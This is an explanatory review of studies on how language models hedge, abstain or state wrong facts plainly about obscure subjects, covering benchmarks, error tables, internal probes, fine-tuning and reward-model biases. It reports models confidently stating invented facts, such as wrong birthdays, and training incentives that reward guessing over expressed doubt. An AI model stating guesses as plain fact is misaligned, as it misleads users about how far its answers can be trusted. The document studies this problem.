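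Vicuna's result is hard to reconcile with the KEEN study, in which Vicuna 13B hedged more on entities it seemed to know less about. The two studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model. Gottesman and Geva also counted requests for more detail, which a prompt asking for very short answers would discourage. At the least, the pattern they found does not hold in every set-up.

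The "unsure" option reduced GPT-4's errors on rare entities, but when it did answer, it was wrong 46% of the time, compared with 37% for popular entities. When asked about the profession of Tj Singh, who worked on the visual effects for the film *John Carter*, it replied "Actor". A reader could not tell this wrong answer from a correct one about a famous person.

How often models say "unsure" also depends on the examples in the prompt. In one test, *Head-to-Tail* replaced the China example with a question and answer from the same template as the question being asked. ChatGPT's "unsure" rate fell from 80% to 64% for rare entities and from 53% to 37% for popular ones. Both rates fell by about 16 points, so the gap between rare and popular entities remained.

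GPT-4 could also have given a useful guess in some of the cases where it replied "unsure". When the team told it to give its best guess if it didn't know, its "unsure" replies to the most popular tenth of questions about popular film entities fell from 22.9% to 14.6%. Correct answers rose by 5.3 points and wrong ones by 3.2, so most of the extra guesses appear to have been right and would have worked well as hedged answers.

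### Evidence from newer models

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. More recent studies cover newer models, but they mostly measure abstention or accuracy. Braslavski and colleagues, for instance, sorted long answers by the popularity of their subjects but scored them only for truth. In a Llama model's answers, 58% of claims about popular rivers were correct, compared with 25% for obscure ones. These scores don't show whether the model sounded less sure about the obscure rivers.

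*KGHaluBench* measures what models do when nobody invites them to abstain. Its creators asked 25 models for a 200-word overview of random Wikidata entities, including three specific facts about each. These are some of the abstention rates:

| Model | Abstained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% |
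| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini about four months apart, yet their rates differ more than 100-fold on the same kind of question. Differences in knowledge can't explain all of this variation. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave a broadly accurate overview for 38.8% of entities. Most of Llama's other replies were split evenly between abstaining and describing the wrong thing, while Gemma abstained on only 2.5% of all questions and described the wrong thing on 58.7%. The developer's training choices may well affect how often a model abstains more than the obscurity of the subject does.

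Invented entities are an extreme case of rarity, because no training text describes them. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains more than 60,000 names made by recombining parts of real ones, such as "London Runway International Auto Fashion Show". None of them occurs in a public collection of 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Jung and Gonen put questions about these names to 21 models, though only six small open models answered the full set. Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain on 7.3% of questions, and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%. On average, the six models failed to abstain on 16.2% of questions about whether something existed, but on 33.4% of questions that assumed it existed and asked what it meant.

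The scoring does not distinguish hedged answers from confident ones, though. A judge model classified each reply as abstaining or not, and Jung and Gonen counted every reply that did not abstain as a hallucination. A cautious guess about what an invented term might mean would presumably get the same score as a detailed fabrication. The meaning of some invented terms is easy to guess. "Levamisole dermatitis", for example, combines the name of a real drug with the medical word for skin inflammation, so a doctor could reasonably say what the phrase would mean if anyone used it.

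Jung and Gonen argue that invented names can stand in for rare real ones, which would make tests much easier to build. But the models that abstained most often on invented names also tended to abstain more often on real ones. A model can therefore do well on a test of invented names by abstaining often in general, even if it can't distinguish questions it would answer correctly from ones it would get wrong.

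In the most recent test on invented entities, Giordano and Razniewski asked for facts as a bare list, so models could not hedge a statement, only include it or leave it out. DeepSeek V3.2 returned 1,944 statements about 43 of the 100 non-existent entities, an average of 45 each. GPT-5.4 averaged about ten per entity it described. Abstention can also depend on the type of subject. In the same study, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, but for no more than 16 of 100 in any other category. The researchers suspect that safety training made the model less likely to list facts about people, in which case these empty lists don't indicate a lack of knowledge.

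One recent study counted phrases of doubt on familiar and unfamiliar questions, but in very small models. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with at most 1.56 billion parameters, none trained as a chatbot, and found that none had learned to express doubt when it lacked knowledge. One of the models, which they trained themselves entirely on Classical Chinese, used phrases such as "do not know" more often in replies to familiar questions (8.3%) than to unfamiliar ones (3.5%). They treat this difference as suggestive, because their seven measurements came from successive stages of a single training run.

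They trace the reversed pattern to the training text. Officials in old Chinese histories often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer, and the model copied this habit. Something similar may explain the behavior of Pythia 12B, which also had no chatbot training, in the KEEN study. People on web forums often ask for help with obscure subjects, and "can anyone help me" sounds like one of their posts. In both cases, the model may have been reproducing how people write about a subject, which only sometimes matches the model's knowledge of it.

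### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to report how often a current frontier model hedges its answers at different levels of popularity. The experiment would take fairly little work, because PopQA already gives page views for every subject and *Head-to-Tail* uses the same templates for popular and rare entities. Researchers could take either set, remove any instruction about uncertainty or brevity, and count the hedges at each level of popularity.

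To isolate the effect of popularity, researchers should keep everything else the same. They might ask only for the birth dates of professional footballers, from famous players to those in minor leagues. Each question should include the player's nationality and club so that no clarifying question is needed. Web search should be off, since being able to look up the answer makes hedging less necessary. If the true rate of hedging were 5% for famous players and 10% for obscure ones, researchers would need about 435 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

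They would also need to count abstentions separately, because the result can depend entirely on how they treat them. Suppose a model gave these replies (the numbers are invented):

| | Famous players | Obscure players |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 465 | 180 |
| Hedged answers | 25 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 300 |
| Total questions | 500 | 500 |

As players become more obscure, hedged answers fall slightly from 5% to 4% of all questions, but double from 5% to 10% of the answers the model gave. If abstentions count as hedges, as they did for most of the phrases in the KEEN study, the hedging rate rises from 7% to 64%. A reader who gets an answer about an obscure player needs the second measure, which shows how often such answers come with a warning.

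Finally, the researchers should ask each question repeatedly to estimate the model's intrinsic confidence. The model will give the same date every time for some obscure players and different dates for some famous ones. If it hedges on obscure players even when its answers are consistent, it is probably reacting to an unfamiliar name. If it hedges mainly when its answers vary, regardless of the player's fame, the hedge gives the reader information about that particular date.

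## Does a hedge mean that the answer is more likely to be wrong?

Usually it does. In studies that compare them, hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. But many unhedged answers are wrong too, so the lack of a hedge is little reason to trust an answer, especially on subjects where a model makes many mistakes.

### From hedging rates to error rates

Sadi and colleagues, who registered their hypotheses in advance, provide the most direct evidence on unprompted hedges. The five open models they tested (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super) hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

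Those percentages start from answers that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. A reader has the reverse problem, because they can see the hedge and want to know the chance of an error. Getting from one to the other takes the overall error rate. Leaving out refusals and requests for more detail, the published figures imply 1,169 answers, of which about 518 (44%) were wrong. The hedged wrong answers are then 24.7% of 518, and the hedged right answers are 11.1% of the other 651:

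| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 | 40.2% |
| All answers | 518 | 651 | 1,169 | 44.3% |

Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 44% for all answers, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time. Hedges were also uncommon, so three-quarters of the errors came without one, which is why the AUROC was only 0.56.

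Some questions are harder than others and some models hedge more than others, which could produce this pattern by itself. Sadi and colleagues allowed for both in a regression, and the odds of a hedge were still 2.45 times as high for a wrong answer as for a right one.

The same calculation works for any error rate if we use odds, meaning the chance of a wrong answer divided by the chance of a right one:

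odds of an error, given a hedge = overall odds × (0.247 ÷ 0.111) ≈ overall odds × 2.2

odds of an error, given no hedge = overall odds × (0.753 ÷ 0.889) ≈ overall odds × 0.85

If models always hedged at these rates, readers would face the following risks:

| Overall error rate | Hedged answers wrong | Unhedged answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 9% |
| 44% | 64% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 77% |

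The bottom row is close to the situation for rare entities in older models. GPT-3 got 81% of the least popular PopQA questions wrong. At that error rate, a reader who trusted only the unhedged answers would still be wrong about three times in four. A hedged answer on a subject where the model is wrong 10% of the time would be far safer than an unhedged answer on one where it is wrong 80% of the time, so the subject of the question can matter much more than the wording of the reply. The projection assumes that models hedge at the same rates on rare subjects, which is uncertain.

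### What the five models' hedges responded to

Sadi and colleagues use "niche" to describe questions on specialist topics, not rare entities. Of the 64 niche questions, 30 cover clinical knowledge or law, and the other 34 come from TruthfulQA, a collection built around popular misconceptions. The models got 57.4% of their answers to niche questions wrong, compared with 34.0% for general ones. A popular misconception is almost the opposite of an obscure subject, because many web pages discuss it. Some of them repeat the mistake, so a model may well give the same wrong answer every time.

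Another limitation is that the researchers grouped answers containing "likely" with plain answers. These figures therefore understate how well hedging warns of a wrong answer if the models used "likely" mostly in wrong answers, and overstate it if they used the word mostly in right ones.

The questions that the researchers repeated with the subject removed are a useful test, because a model that answers one has to guess whom or what the user means. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, up from 39.1% for the full questions. Splitting the answers by question form gives these error rates, calculated from the published percentages:

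| | Hedged answers wrong | Unhedged answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full question | 64% | 35% |
| Subject removed | 64% | 49% |

Removing the subject made unhedged answers much less reliable, while hedged answers stayed about as reliable as before. The models hedged more, but the extra hedges were mostly on right answers, where the hedging rate doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. Among wrong answers, the rate rose from 22.3% to 27.3%, which could easily be due to chance. The models named the subject they had assumed or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of 471 answers.

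Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged 18%. Gemma may also hedge more of its right answers, so these figures alone don't show that its hedges are a better sign that an answer is wrong.

### Hedges on request

Models hedge more when prompted to, and hedging was already linked to errors in older models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude, on 284 multiple-choice questions. About 5% of answers contained any epistemic marker with the basic prompt, compared with about 65% when the models were prompted to give their level of certainty.

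Answers with a hedge were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers with a booster such as "I'm certain". Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Hedged answers were therefore little better than guessing, but boosted answers were still wrong 47% of the time. Six of the nine models used boosters more often than hedges, which Zhou and colleagues link to human raters' dislike of hedged text.

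Part of the gap between 53% and 32% may come from differences between the models. The two smaller ones, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used more hedges than boosters. If they also made more mistakes, pooling all nine models would make hedges look like a better sign of error than they were within any one model.

A more recent experiment produced hedges in clear grades. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a system for questions where the information supplied to a model may conflict with what it already knows. It works in three steps:

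1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the question, six times over. For a question about Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser, all six runs included the correct note that it was Tinbergen. A false note about Tinbergen's own adviser appeared in only one.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true, using the number of runs that contained it and other clues. It also considers how useful the note is, then attaches "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
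3. The model answers in two parts, one for the supplied information and one beginning "As far as I know". Its instructions are to use hedges that match those on the notes.

The researchers then checked the "As far as I know" claims from two open models, grouped by the wording the model had chosen:

| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B: answers | Qwen3.5-35B: right | Llama 3.1 8B: answers | Llama 3.1 8B: right |
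|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No such wording | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

For both models, accuracy fell at each weaker level. Much of this pattern came from the trained network, which had chosen the hedges on the notes before the model wrote its answer. The result shows that models can pass on a useful grading, which is easier than producing one.

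Despite the instruction, Qwen left out any such wording in 67% of its answers and Llama in 29% (bottom row). These plain claims were about as reliable as the average claim across all four rows, which was right 62% of the time for Qwen and 60% for Llama. A reader who took plain wording to mean "I am confident" would have overestimated how reliable the claims were.

If we rank the plain claims between "I am confident" and "I believe", the AUROC calculated from the counts is about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama. The network's own scores separated true notes from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. The comparison is rough because notes and final claims aren't the same thing, but a good deal of the information seems to be lost when the model words its claims.

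### Does a hedge mean the same thing on every topic?

A hedge would be more useful if readers could learn from experience how often a given phrase comes with a right answer. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether that is possible. They prompted seven models to use epistemic markers on seven sets of questions, including general knowledge, medicine, law and arithmetic. For each phrase they calculated:

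marker confidence = right answers containing the phrase ÷ all answers containing the phrase

They worked out these values on one part of each question set, then used them to predict accuracy on other questions. On new questions from the same set, the average calibration error was 8 percentage points. On questions from a different set, it was 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points they got by asking the models for a numerical confidence.

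The main reason is that the accuracy of answers containing each phrase rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole question set, with an average correlation of 0.76. This is the same effect as in the odds calculation above, where a hedge raises or lowers the chance of an error from its starting level. Someone who asked a model about famous people to learn how often its "probably" answers are right would overestimate that rate for obscure people.

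The ranking of the phrases from most to least safe also changed a lot between question sets, so a reader can't rely on "fairly certain" being safer than "possibly". The average rank correlation between sets was only 0.21, and the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.37. More accurate models tended to have steadier rankings, although seven models is a small sample for a trend.

Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure that only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set included a phrase with an accuracy below 10%. This seems too harsh, because two of their question sets are yes-or-no and four are multiple choice. A pure guess on those sets would be right between a fifth and half of the time, so a phrase that meant "I have no idea" should have an accuracy in that range.

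### Does each model have its own code?

A model may misjudge what it knows and still use words like "probably" consistently. If it is consistently wrong on many questions about one topic, its "probably" answers will be less accurate there, but the word may still express the same level of intrinsic confidence. Liu and Cohan looked for this consistency by averaging the intrinsic confidence for each marker, which they call marker internal confidence.

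The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system prompt asked for a short answer that hedged "precisely", with at most one marker per sentence. Unlike Yona and colleagues, the researchers counted a repeated reply as half a contradiction if it neither supported nor contradicted the sentence. This partly fixes the problem with refusals, because a model that answers once and then declines 20 times should get a confidence of about 0.5 instead of 1.

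The 11 question sets included PopQA, with its many rare entities, SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and SciQ, a set of school science questions. These are some of the values for the open model Qwen3-32B:

| Marker | PopQA | SimpleQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
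| apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

On PopQA, the markers rank sensibly by confidence, from "probably" down to "possibly". But the whole range is only 0.16 wide, while the confidence behind a single marker typically varied by 0.13 to 0.18 from sentence to sentence. A reader can therefore infer little from one "possibly" about how that answer differs from one with "probably".

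The differences between question sets are much larger than those between words. Qwen3-32B was more consistent when it wrote "possibly" about science (0.86) than when it wrote "probably" about PopQA's subjects (0.66). The ranking of the words also changes on SimpleQA, where "might" is at the top. A user who had learned from science questions how to interpret each hedge would be badly misled when asking about a little-known film director.

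Leaving out unhedged sentences lowers the average rank correlation between question sets from 0.73 to 0.39 across all 13 models. The correlation falls for 11 of the models, including GPT-5, from 0.83 to 0.33, and Gemini 3 Flash, from 0.76 to 0.03, which is almost no stable order. It barely changes for Qwen3-1.7B and rises from 0.68 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Unhedged sentences do not always reflect high confidence. On SciQ, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an average confidence of 0.74, lower than the 0.81 for sentences with "most likely".

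In a single answer, a hedge can match the model's confidence even less closely than it does on average. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, but its intrinsic confidence in that sentence was 1. GPT-5 wrote that it was "not completely sure" who had written the pilot episode of *Lost*, but its confidence was 0.80, compared with an average of 0.26 for that phrase on PopQA.

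The markers do show some pattern. In Liu and Cohan's plots, the values for larger models often formed several clusters instead of one, so these models may use many interchangeable words for a few rough levels of doubt. Markers in right answers also tended to have higher internal confidence than those in wrong answers. This fits the other studies, in which hedges carry some information about errors but too little to grade individual answers.

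### Hedging in reasoning models

Reasoning models often fill their working with doubts and corrections. Gani and colleagues examined step by step whether those doubts match the model's confidence. To estimate that confidence by resampling, they kept everything up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. They did this for up to 20 steps per answer.

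These are the accuracy and average decisiveness of two reasoning models on the five sets of problems:

| Problems | DeepSeek-R1-8B: right | DeepSeek-R1-8B: decisiveness | QwQ-32B: right | QwQ-32B: decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 63% | 0.83 | 87% | 0.75 |
| Legal reasoning | 76% | 0.67 | 82% | 0.62 |
| Multi-step puzzles | 64% | 0.67 | 65% | 0.54 |
| Graduate-level questions | 40% | 0.74 | 47% | 0.68 |
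| Expert questions (HLE) | 6% | 0.68 | 11% | 0.55 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B sounded slightly more confident on the expert questions than on legal reasoning, though it got 6% of the expert questions right and 76% of the legal ones. QwQ-32B sounded somewhat less decisive on the expert questions than on most others, but about as decisive as it did on the puzzles, which it got right six times as often.

Wording was also only weakly related to consistency. The average rank correlation between decisiveness and the resampling estimate was 0.10 for whole pieces of working and 0.16 for single steps. The correlation with the estimate from word probabilities was much higher, at 0.63 and 0.45, but those probabilities depend directly on the words the model writes, so they may partly measure its style.

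Gani and colleagues then compared two ordinary chatbots with versions that had received further training on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. On the graduate-level questions, the extra training had these effects:

| | Decisiveness | Confidence from internal activity | Typical length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.80 | 0.84 | 800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 0.46 | 0.89 | 7,300 |
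| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 0.96 | 0.91 | 800 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 0.58 | 0.93 | 8,100 |

Both models came to sound far more hesitant, while this estimate of their confidence rose slightly. The estimate from word probabilities rose for Llama and fell for Qwen, but both changes were much smaller than the change in wording. The models probably learned the self-questioning style of DeepSeek-R1's solutions along with its methods.

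This evidence concerns the model's reasoning, not the final reply that most users read, and none of the five problem sets tests knowledge of rare entities. A phrase such as "maybe it's 1984" may also serve a different purpose in the reasoning, where a model can raise a possibility to check it. Still, a user who opens the reasoning behind a footballer's date of birth should not infer much from its tone. The full DeepSeek-R1 sounded less decisive than the small 8B model derived from it on both problem sets where the team compared them, although it got more answers right.

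## Why do models state wrong facts about obscure subjects so plainly?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn. The prompt asked for a date in digits, which left no room for a hedge, but the model could have declined to answer.

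A model may state a wrong fact plainly because nothing inside it distinguishes a guess from a remembered fact. Or it may have an internal signal that does, but training has not connected that signal to the wording of its replies. Developers need to know which is the case, because a model without such a signal can't learn to hedge in the right places.

DeepSeek's changing dates suggest that it had information about its uncertainty but did not use it. Tomani and colleagues found that variation between repeated answers predicted errors much better than hedge words did, which supports this interpretation.

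### Confidence in familiar names

Some evidence suggests that wrong answers can resemble right ones inside a model. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and four versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen on about 26,000 questions about who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. It measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer. By this measure, the models were far too confident. Qwen2.5-32B's confidence averaged 0.80 on the basketball birthplace questions, but it answered only 8% of them correctly.

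The researchers suspected that models fall back on familiar names when they fail to recall the right one. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about it, and its association with the subject by the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both. These are the results for the wrong answers of the five open models:

| Question | Wrong answer more popular than the right one | Wrong answer more associated with the subject than the right one |
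|---|---|---|
| Film director | 48–64% | 5–10% |
| Song performer | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Player's birthplace | 69–79% | 33–47% |

The figures for films and songs are less striking than they look, because if a model answered each question with the correct answer to another question picked at random, the wrong name would be more popular than the right one about half the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong film directors were less well known than the correct ones, with a median of 5 language editions against 21.

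When GPT-3.5 Turbo gets a basketball player's birthplace wrong, it tends to name a famous city. Its wrong cities had a median of 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the true birthplaces, and its 8,667 wrong answers included only about 1,150 different cities. A large city is a sensible guess, since more players come from Los Angeles than from any small town, but the guess is usually wrong.

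Ni and colleagues then looked at what accompanies high confidence in a wrong answer. They used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things rise together after removing the influence of the other measures. The ranges below cover six models for films and songs but only three for basketball, because the team left out the Qwen2.5 models for getting so few birthplaces right.

| Correlation with confidence in wrong answers | Films | Songs | Basketball |
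|---|---|---|---|
| Association between subject and answer | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Popularity of the answer | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

When models named the wrong director of a film or performer of a song, they were more confident if that name often appears alongside the film or song. The effect was strongest in GPT-3.5 Turbo and was no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models. With the other measures held fixed, confidence in a wrong name was hardly lower for more obscure films and songs.

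Basketball is the exception. Few Wikipedia documents mention both a player and a city, so the association measure barely varies and can't explain much. Instead, confidence in a wrong birthplace rose slightly with the player's fame.

These correlations don't establish that popularity causes overconfidence, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. The way they average probabilities could also favour famous names. Suppose a model gives "Steven" a probability of 0.2 as a director's first name, and "Spielberg" a probability of 1 after "Steven". The average is 0.6, although the model had only a 20% chance of producing the full name. The surname of a little-known Steven would be harder to predict, which would lower the average.

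The study did not measure wording either. A model would probably state a high-probability answer plainly, but that is an inference. Even these inflated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84. Unprompted hedges were far worse at this in Tomani's and Sadi's studies, though those studies used other models and questions.

### Errors about obscure subjects look different inside the model

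In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each complete 12,293 sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked the flow of information inside each model from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

If the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, the answer had depended on the name. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace is using a real association, because many texts mention the two together. A smaller change meant that the model would have given much the same answer for anybody. The paper's example is "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model had no relevant information.

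For Llama 3 8B, the mix of answers depended heavily on how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page:

| Type of answer | Least viewed subjects | Most viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, drawing on a real association | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, with little dependence on the name | 94% | 34% |

Almost all errors about obscure subjects were of the Portland kind, and these were easy to tell from correct answers. The AUROCs for Llama were:

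| Signal | Portland-type errors | Chicago-type errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's final internal state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

So a model's internal state when it invents a birthplace for an unknown person usually differs from its state when it recalls one. The errors that look like recall are mostly about famous people. Ni and colleagues emphasize association, but their data are compatible with this. For four of their five open models, the typical director named in error was not mentioned in any Wikipedia document that also mentioned the film.

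The two types of error are less distinct than their labels make them sound. Because the dividing line is an average over correct answers, many correct answers must fall below it too. Using blocked information to sort the errors also guarantees some of the internal differences found afterward, though the probe on the final state is a more independent check.

A researcher's probe can read a signal that has no influence on what the model writes. To test whether this signal could affect the reply, Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 Portland-type errors, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. It then refused 82% of new Portland-type questions. When they trained it on Chicago-type errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that type. The model trained on Portland-type errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly,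 so the signal is far from reliable. But 2,000 examples were enough to connect the signal to the model's wording, which suggests that ordinary training hadn't done so.

### Plain wording starts with the training text

Reference works state dates of birth without hedging. During pretraining, a model learns to continue such text, so it will also state them without hedging.

Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why a model will get some birthdays wrong, even if every date in its training text is right. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. Under simplifying assumptions, the error rate after pretraining is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, minus small corrections. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

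The argument assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, and pretraining tends to make them so. But a calibrated model does not have to express doubt in words. If it gives 20 February 1984 a probability of 40% as Jerome Messam's birthday, it can write that date in 40% of its replies and other dates in the rest. Each reply states a date plainly, and the uncertainty only appears when somebody asks many times.

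Developers next fine-tune the model, training it on example questions with good answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the examples a model cannot answer from its own knowledge particularly influence how it later responds to unfamiliar questions. Training pushes the model to reproduce the expected answers. When it lacks the fact, the best it can do is learn what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like, and it later gives that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

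They tested this on Llama 2 7B with a collection of trivia questions. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they asked it 12 times before fine-tuning and counted the wrong answers. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model:

| Fine-tuning examples | Replies as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, correct answers on the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
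| The same number of "I don't know" answers, spread at random | No change in how often it said "I don't know" |

The last two versions were trained on the same number of "I don't know" examples, but only the one whose examples were paired with unfamiliar questions learned when to use the phrase.

The copying can be literal. In a multiple-choice experiment where the expected answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, the model drifted towards the same split on new unfamiliar questions, whatever the right answer was.

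The study tested "I don't know" answers rather than hedges, but the same mechanism could easily produce plain answers about obscure people. A person who writes an example answer about a minor footballer will probably look up his date of birth and state it. The example doesn't show the lookup, so the model can learn from it only that a question about an unfamiliar footballer calls for a precise date in a plain sentence.

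### Reward models mark hedges down

Many developers then train a chatbot on people's preferences. Annotators compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. The usual formula is:

chance that people prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ, as in the KEEN probe, gives a number between 0 and 1. The chatbot then practises writing replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

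Zhou and colleagues examined this stage as a possible source of overconfidence. They used an open reward model from 2023 to score replies to questions about capital cities, built from 30 common phrases such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86. By the formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that people prefer the plain one.

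The annotators' preferences were much milder. In the rated texts used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They did not favour boosters, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The reward model seems to have turned a slight dislike of hedges into a heavy penalty, though the comparison is difficult because the model scored short replies about capitals and the annotators rated full-length texts.

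Annotators may also have rejected some of the hedged texts because they were wrong. Hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, so a person who picked the better answer each time would reject more of them, even without disliking hedging. We can't tell from the rated texts whether annotators disliked the hedging or the errors.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed this difficulty for reward models by keeping the answer the same and changing only the wording. They compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". Their five reward models included the one Zhou and colleagues had tested and the leader of a current ranking. If a reward model can answer the question, they argue, it should rank the four possible replies as follows:

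correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five got the bottom of this ranking wrong, scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong answers. Their accuracy at choosing a right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

Fein and colleagues found that the penalty for hedging was fairly simple. They identified the direction in each model's internal activity that best separated hedged replies from direct ones, and subtracted it. The models then scored direct answers higher on questions where they could pick out the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they could not. The models evidently contained some information about their own reliability, which a general penalty on hedging had hidden.

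The same bias affects confidence stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to otherwise identical replies. The reward models they tested consistently gave higher scores to replies with the higher number, even when annotators had rejected those replies. The team also tested two chatbots, whose confidence scores covered much of the scale from 0 to 10 before preference training but were mostly high afterwards. Both sets of results suggest that this kind of training discourages expressions of doubt, although a number at the end of a reply isn't the same as a hedge within it.

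Zhou and colleagues found a similar change in wording. When they prompted older models for their level of certainty, the GPT-3 versions without preference training used more hedges than boosters, and the version with preference training did the opposite.

None of these experiments focused on obscure subjects, but their results still apply to them, because a penalty for hedging on every subject does the most harm where the most answers are wrong. It is harder to say how far current chatbots are still trained with such a penalty, because the leading companies do not publish their reward models.

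### Scoring that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it. A version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

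They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a model should answer only when it is more than t sure, the deduction is:

penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

An answer with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × penalty

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than t. For t = 75%, the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula).

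Suppose a model's best guess at Messam's date of birth has a 40% chance of being right. If the grader checks only the date, the expected scores are:

| Scoring rule | Plain answer | Hedged answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 (t = 50%) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 (t = 75%) | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |

The table also shows plain and hedged guesses earning exactly the same score. Scoring without a penalty therefore explains why a model would guess instead of declining, but not why it would state the guess plainly. Kalai and colleagues write that these tests give no credit for expressing uncertainty. That is true of a refusal, but "I'm not sure, but I think it was 2 April 1985" would normally pass if the date is right. Because the tests neither reward nor penalise hedging, the pressure towards plain wording has to come from somewhere else,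 such as the example answers or the reward models.

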